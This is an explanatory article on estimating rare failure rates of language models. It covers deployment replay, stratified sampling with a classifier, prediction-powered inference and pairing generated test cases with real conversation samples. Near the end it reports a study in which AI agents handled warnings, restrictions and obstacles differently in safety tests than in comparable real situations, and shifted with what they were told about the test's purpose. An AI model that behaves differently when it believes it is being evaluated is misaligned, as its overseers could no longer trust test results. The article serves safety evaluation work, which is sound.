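A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a replay of one million. A service with 100 million conversations a week would still have ten such failures a week. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

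Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities the old model lacked. If the fraud developer adds a payment tool, no logged conversation will involve it. Even without new tools, the mix of conversations changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers now think it would have been better to use only the most recent conversations.

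Replays are also limited for conversations that drift slowly towards harm, because each replay includes the old model's previous replies. A new model might have stopped the drift several messages earlier, or started it sooner. OpenAI simulates only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating more replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts covered ordinary ChatGPT use, where such drift is probably rare.

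A less obvious problem is that OpenAI uses the same grader to forecast the failure rate and to measure it in real conversations, so the two figures can match even if the grader misses half of the failures. A forecast of 5 per 100,000 would then match a measured rate of 5 when the true rate was 10. Agreement between the figures shows that the simulation is realistic, but people have to read replies, including some that the grader didn't flag, to find out whether the grader is right.

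### Labelling a log efficiently

Reading replies is expensive when almost all of them are harmless. In the fraud developer's log, 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations are relevant. If people label a random 2,000, they will find about 20 relevant ones. The standard error of the estimated total is

100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99/2,000) ≈ 222

so the developer could easily get an estimate of 600 or 1,400.

A classifier can help the developer learn more from the same number of labels. Suppose the developer trains one to separate the generated items from the log. It flags 2,000 conversations, of which 800 are relevant. The other 98,000 include 200 relevant ones that it missed. The developer then has people label a random 500 of the flagged conversations and a random 1,500 of the rest. Survey statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. On average, the results are as follows.

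| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Conversations labeled | 500 | 1,500 |
| Relevant ones found | 200 | 3 |
| Estimated total | 800 | about 200 |
| Standard error | 44 | 114 |

The combined standard error is √(44² + 114²), or about 122. To get the same standard error from a simple random sample, people would have to label about 6,600 conversations.

People check random samples of both the conversations the classifier flags and the ones it doesn't, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but still right on average. The developer also knows every conversation's chance of being labelled, which is one in four if the classifier flagged it and about one in 65 if it didn't. SAR methods need these probabilities, which nobody knows for a generator. Neither is zero, and the labellers record negatives too, so the developer no longer has to estimate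 the class prior from positives alone.

Most of the remaining error comes from the unflagged conversations. Each relevant conversation that people find there adds 65 to the estimate. With three found, the exact 95% interval for the number that the classifier missed runs from about 40 to 570. The same audit would have a 5% chance of finding none. Moving more labels to the flagged group, where people find far more relevant conversations, makes the estimate worse. An even split of 1,000 and 1,000 would raise the standard error to 143. The best split is about 360 flagged and 1,640 unflagged, with a standard error of 121, so the original plan was nearly ideal.

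The same approach could make it easier to look for rare failures in replays. OpenAI's researchers suggest, as future work, skewing the sample towards conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the skew. This would help with failures that are rare but recognisable, but not much with a failure that nothing in the conversation predicts, because the developer wouldn't know which conversations to sample more often.

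### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes people have already labeled a simple random sample, and the developer also has a machine's labels for the whole log. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. The method starts from the machine's average and subtracts the machine's average error, which it measures on the cases that people labeled:

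estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) − *y*<sub>j</sub>]

The first sum is over all *N* cases with machine labels *f*, and the second is over the *n* cases that also have human labels *y*. In the log, the classifier flags 2% of conversations. Among the 2,000 that people labeled, it flags about 40 and people find about 20 relevant, so it overcounts by one percentage point. The corrected estimate is 2% − 1% = 1%, or 1,000 conversations, which matches the true number.

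Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator. They extend it to medians, regression and other problems, with confidence intervals that are valid even if the machine is inaccurate. The same correction works when a model judges responses instead of flagging conversations. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to search results, including in a live test with users.

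When a behaviour is rare, however, the basic method can be less precise than using the human labels alone, because its precision depends on how often the machine and the people disagree. The classifier flags 1,200 harmless conversations and misses 200 relevant ones, for 1,400 errors in total. If the log is the whole population of interest, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives a standard error of about 264, compared with 222 from the 2,000 human labels alone. As a rough rule, the basic method helps only if the machine makes fewer errors than there are positives. A classifier with 100 false alarms and 100 misses would reduce the standard error to 100.

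*PPI++* (2023), which introduced the method Fiedler tested on model judges, solves this by giving the machine's labels a weight, λ. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only human labels, and at λ = 1, it is the same as the basic method's. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as human labels alone, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. In the example, the best λ is about 0.4, because 40% of flagged conversations are relevant and almost none of the others are, and using it reduces the standard error to 184.

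That is better than 222 but clearly worse than the 122 from stratified sampling, although both use the same classifier and 2,000 human labels. A random sample of 2,000 contains only about 40 flagged conversations, while the stratified plan includes 500. A developer who hasn't collected labels should therefore use the classifier to decide which conversations people read. Prediction-powered inference is more useful when the human labels already exist. More machine labels would add very little here. Treating the log as a sample from a larger stream of conversations raises the basic method's standard error only from 264 to 267, and a log ten times as long could lower it by at most 3.

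In the standard version of the method, the cases with human labels must come from the same population as the rest. Generated items don't meet this condition. Suppose people confirm that all 1,000 generated items are relevant, and the classifier flags 950 of them, an undercount of five points. A developer who used that figure to correct the classifier's estimate of 2% would conclude that 7% of the log is relevant, seven times the true share. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some differences between populations, but the developer would still have to know how the populations differ, and doesn't.

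### Combining generated cases with random samples

Generated cases and random samples are good at answering different questions.

| Question | Better source |
|---|---|
| Can the model fail in this way at all? | Generated cases |
| How common is this kind of conversation? | A random or stratified sample of real use |
| How often does the model fail in a rare kind of conversation? | Realistic generated cases, checked against real ones |
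| Which kinds did the generator leave out? | Random conversations that the classifier didn't flag |
| What will happen with a tool that nobody has used yet? | Generated cases |

OpenAI already runs both kinds of test, using Deployment Simulation alongside its fixed tests and adversarial audits. The developer can also use each kind to improve the other, as the fraud example shows.

Suppose that all 100 conversations with tools are among the 200 that the classifier missed, because it learned from generated items and none of those involved tools. The 1,500 unflagged conversations that people read will contain one or two of them on average, with a 78% chance of at least one. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have a slightly better chance, 87%, because it would include more unflagged conversations. With either sample, a few days of reading would probably reveal a kind of conversation that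 the generator would never have written.

One or two examples are far too few to measure a failure rate, but they are enough to show the developer what to generate. The developer can generate 300 realistic conversations with tools, run the model on them and find that it fails in about 40%, with a standard error of about three percentage points. The audit's estimate of the number of real conversations with tools is much less precise, at 100 with a standard error of about 81. Multiplying the two estimates gives 40 failures, which could be wrong by 30 or more in either direction, almost entirely because of the uncertain count.

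The generated items can help with this too, if the developer adds them to the classifier's training data and searches the log again. If the new classifier flags 300 more conversations, people can read them all and count exactly how many involve tools, say 90. The developer then needs a fresh random sample of what is still unflagged, because the first sample helped to shape the new classifier and would make it look better than it is. The fresh sample may also contain another kind of conversation that nobody had thought of, in which case the developer can repeat the process.

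Multiplying a count from real use by a failure rate from generated cases assumes that the model behaves the same way in both, but there is direct evidence that it may not. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved its success rate in opposite directions. So at least some tests overstate how often agents fail, perhaps because the agents misunderstand what they are supposed to do.

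Once an audit has found some real conversations of a given kind, the developer can check this assumption. Suppose the model fails in 30 of 100 generated conversations that drift towards fraud, because the imagined users are more persistent than real ones. The developer then replays 100 real conversations of that kind, and the model fails in 10. The difference of 20 points is more than three times its standard error, so the developer can be confident that the generated conversations are too provocative and use the real rate instead. The same check can detect only very large differences for conversations with tools, because the log contains only 100 of them and people may have found only a few.
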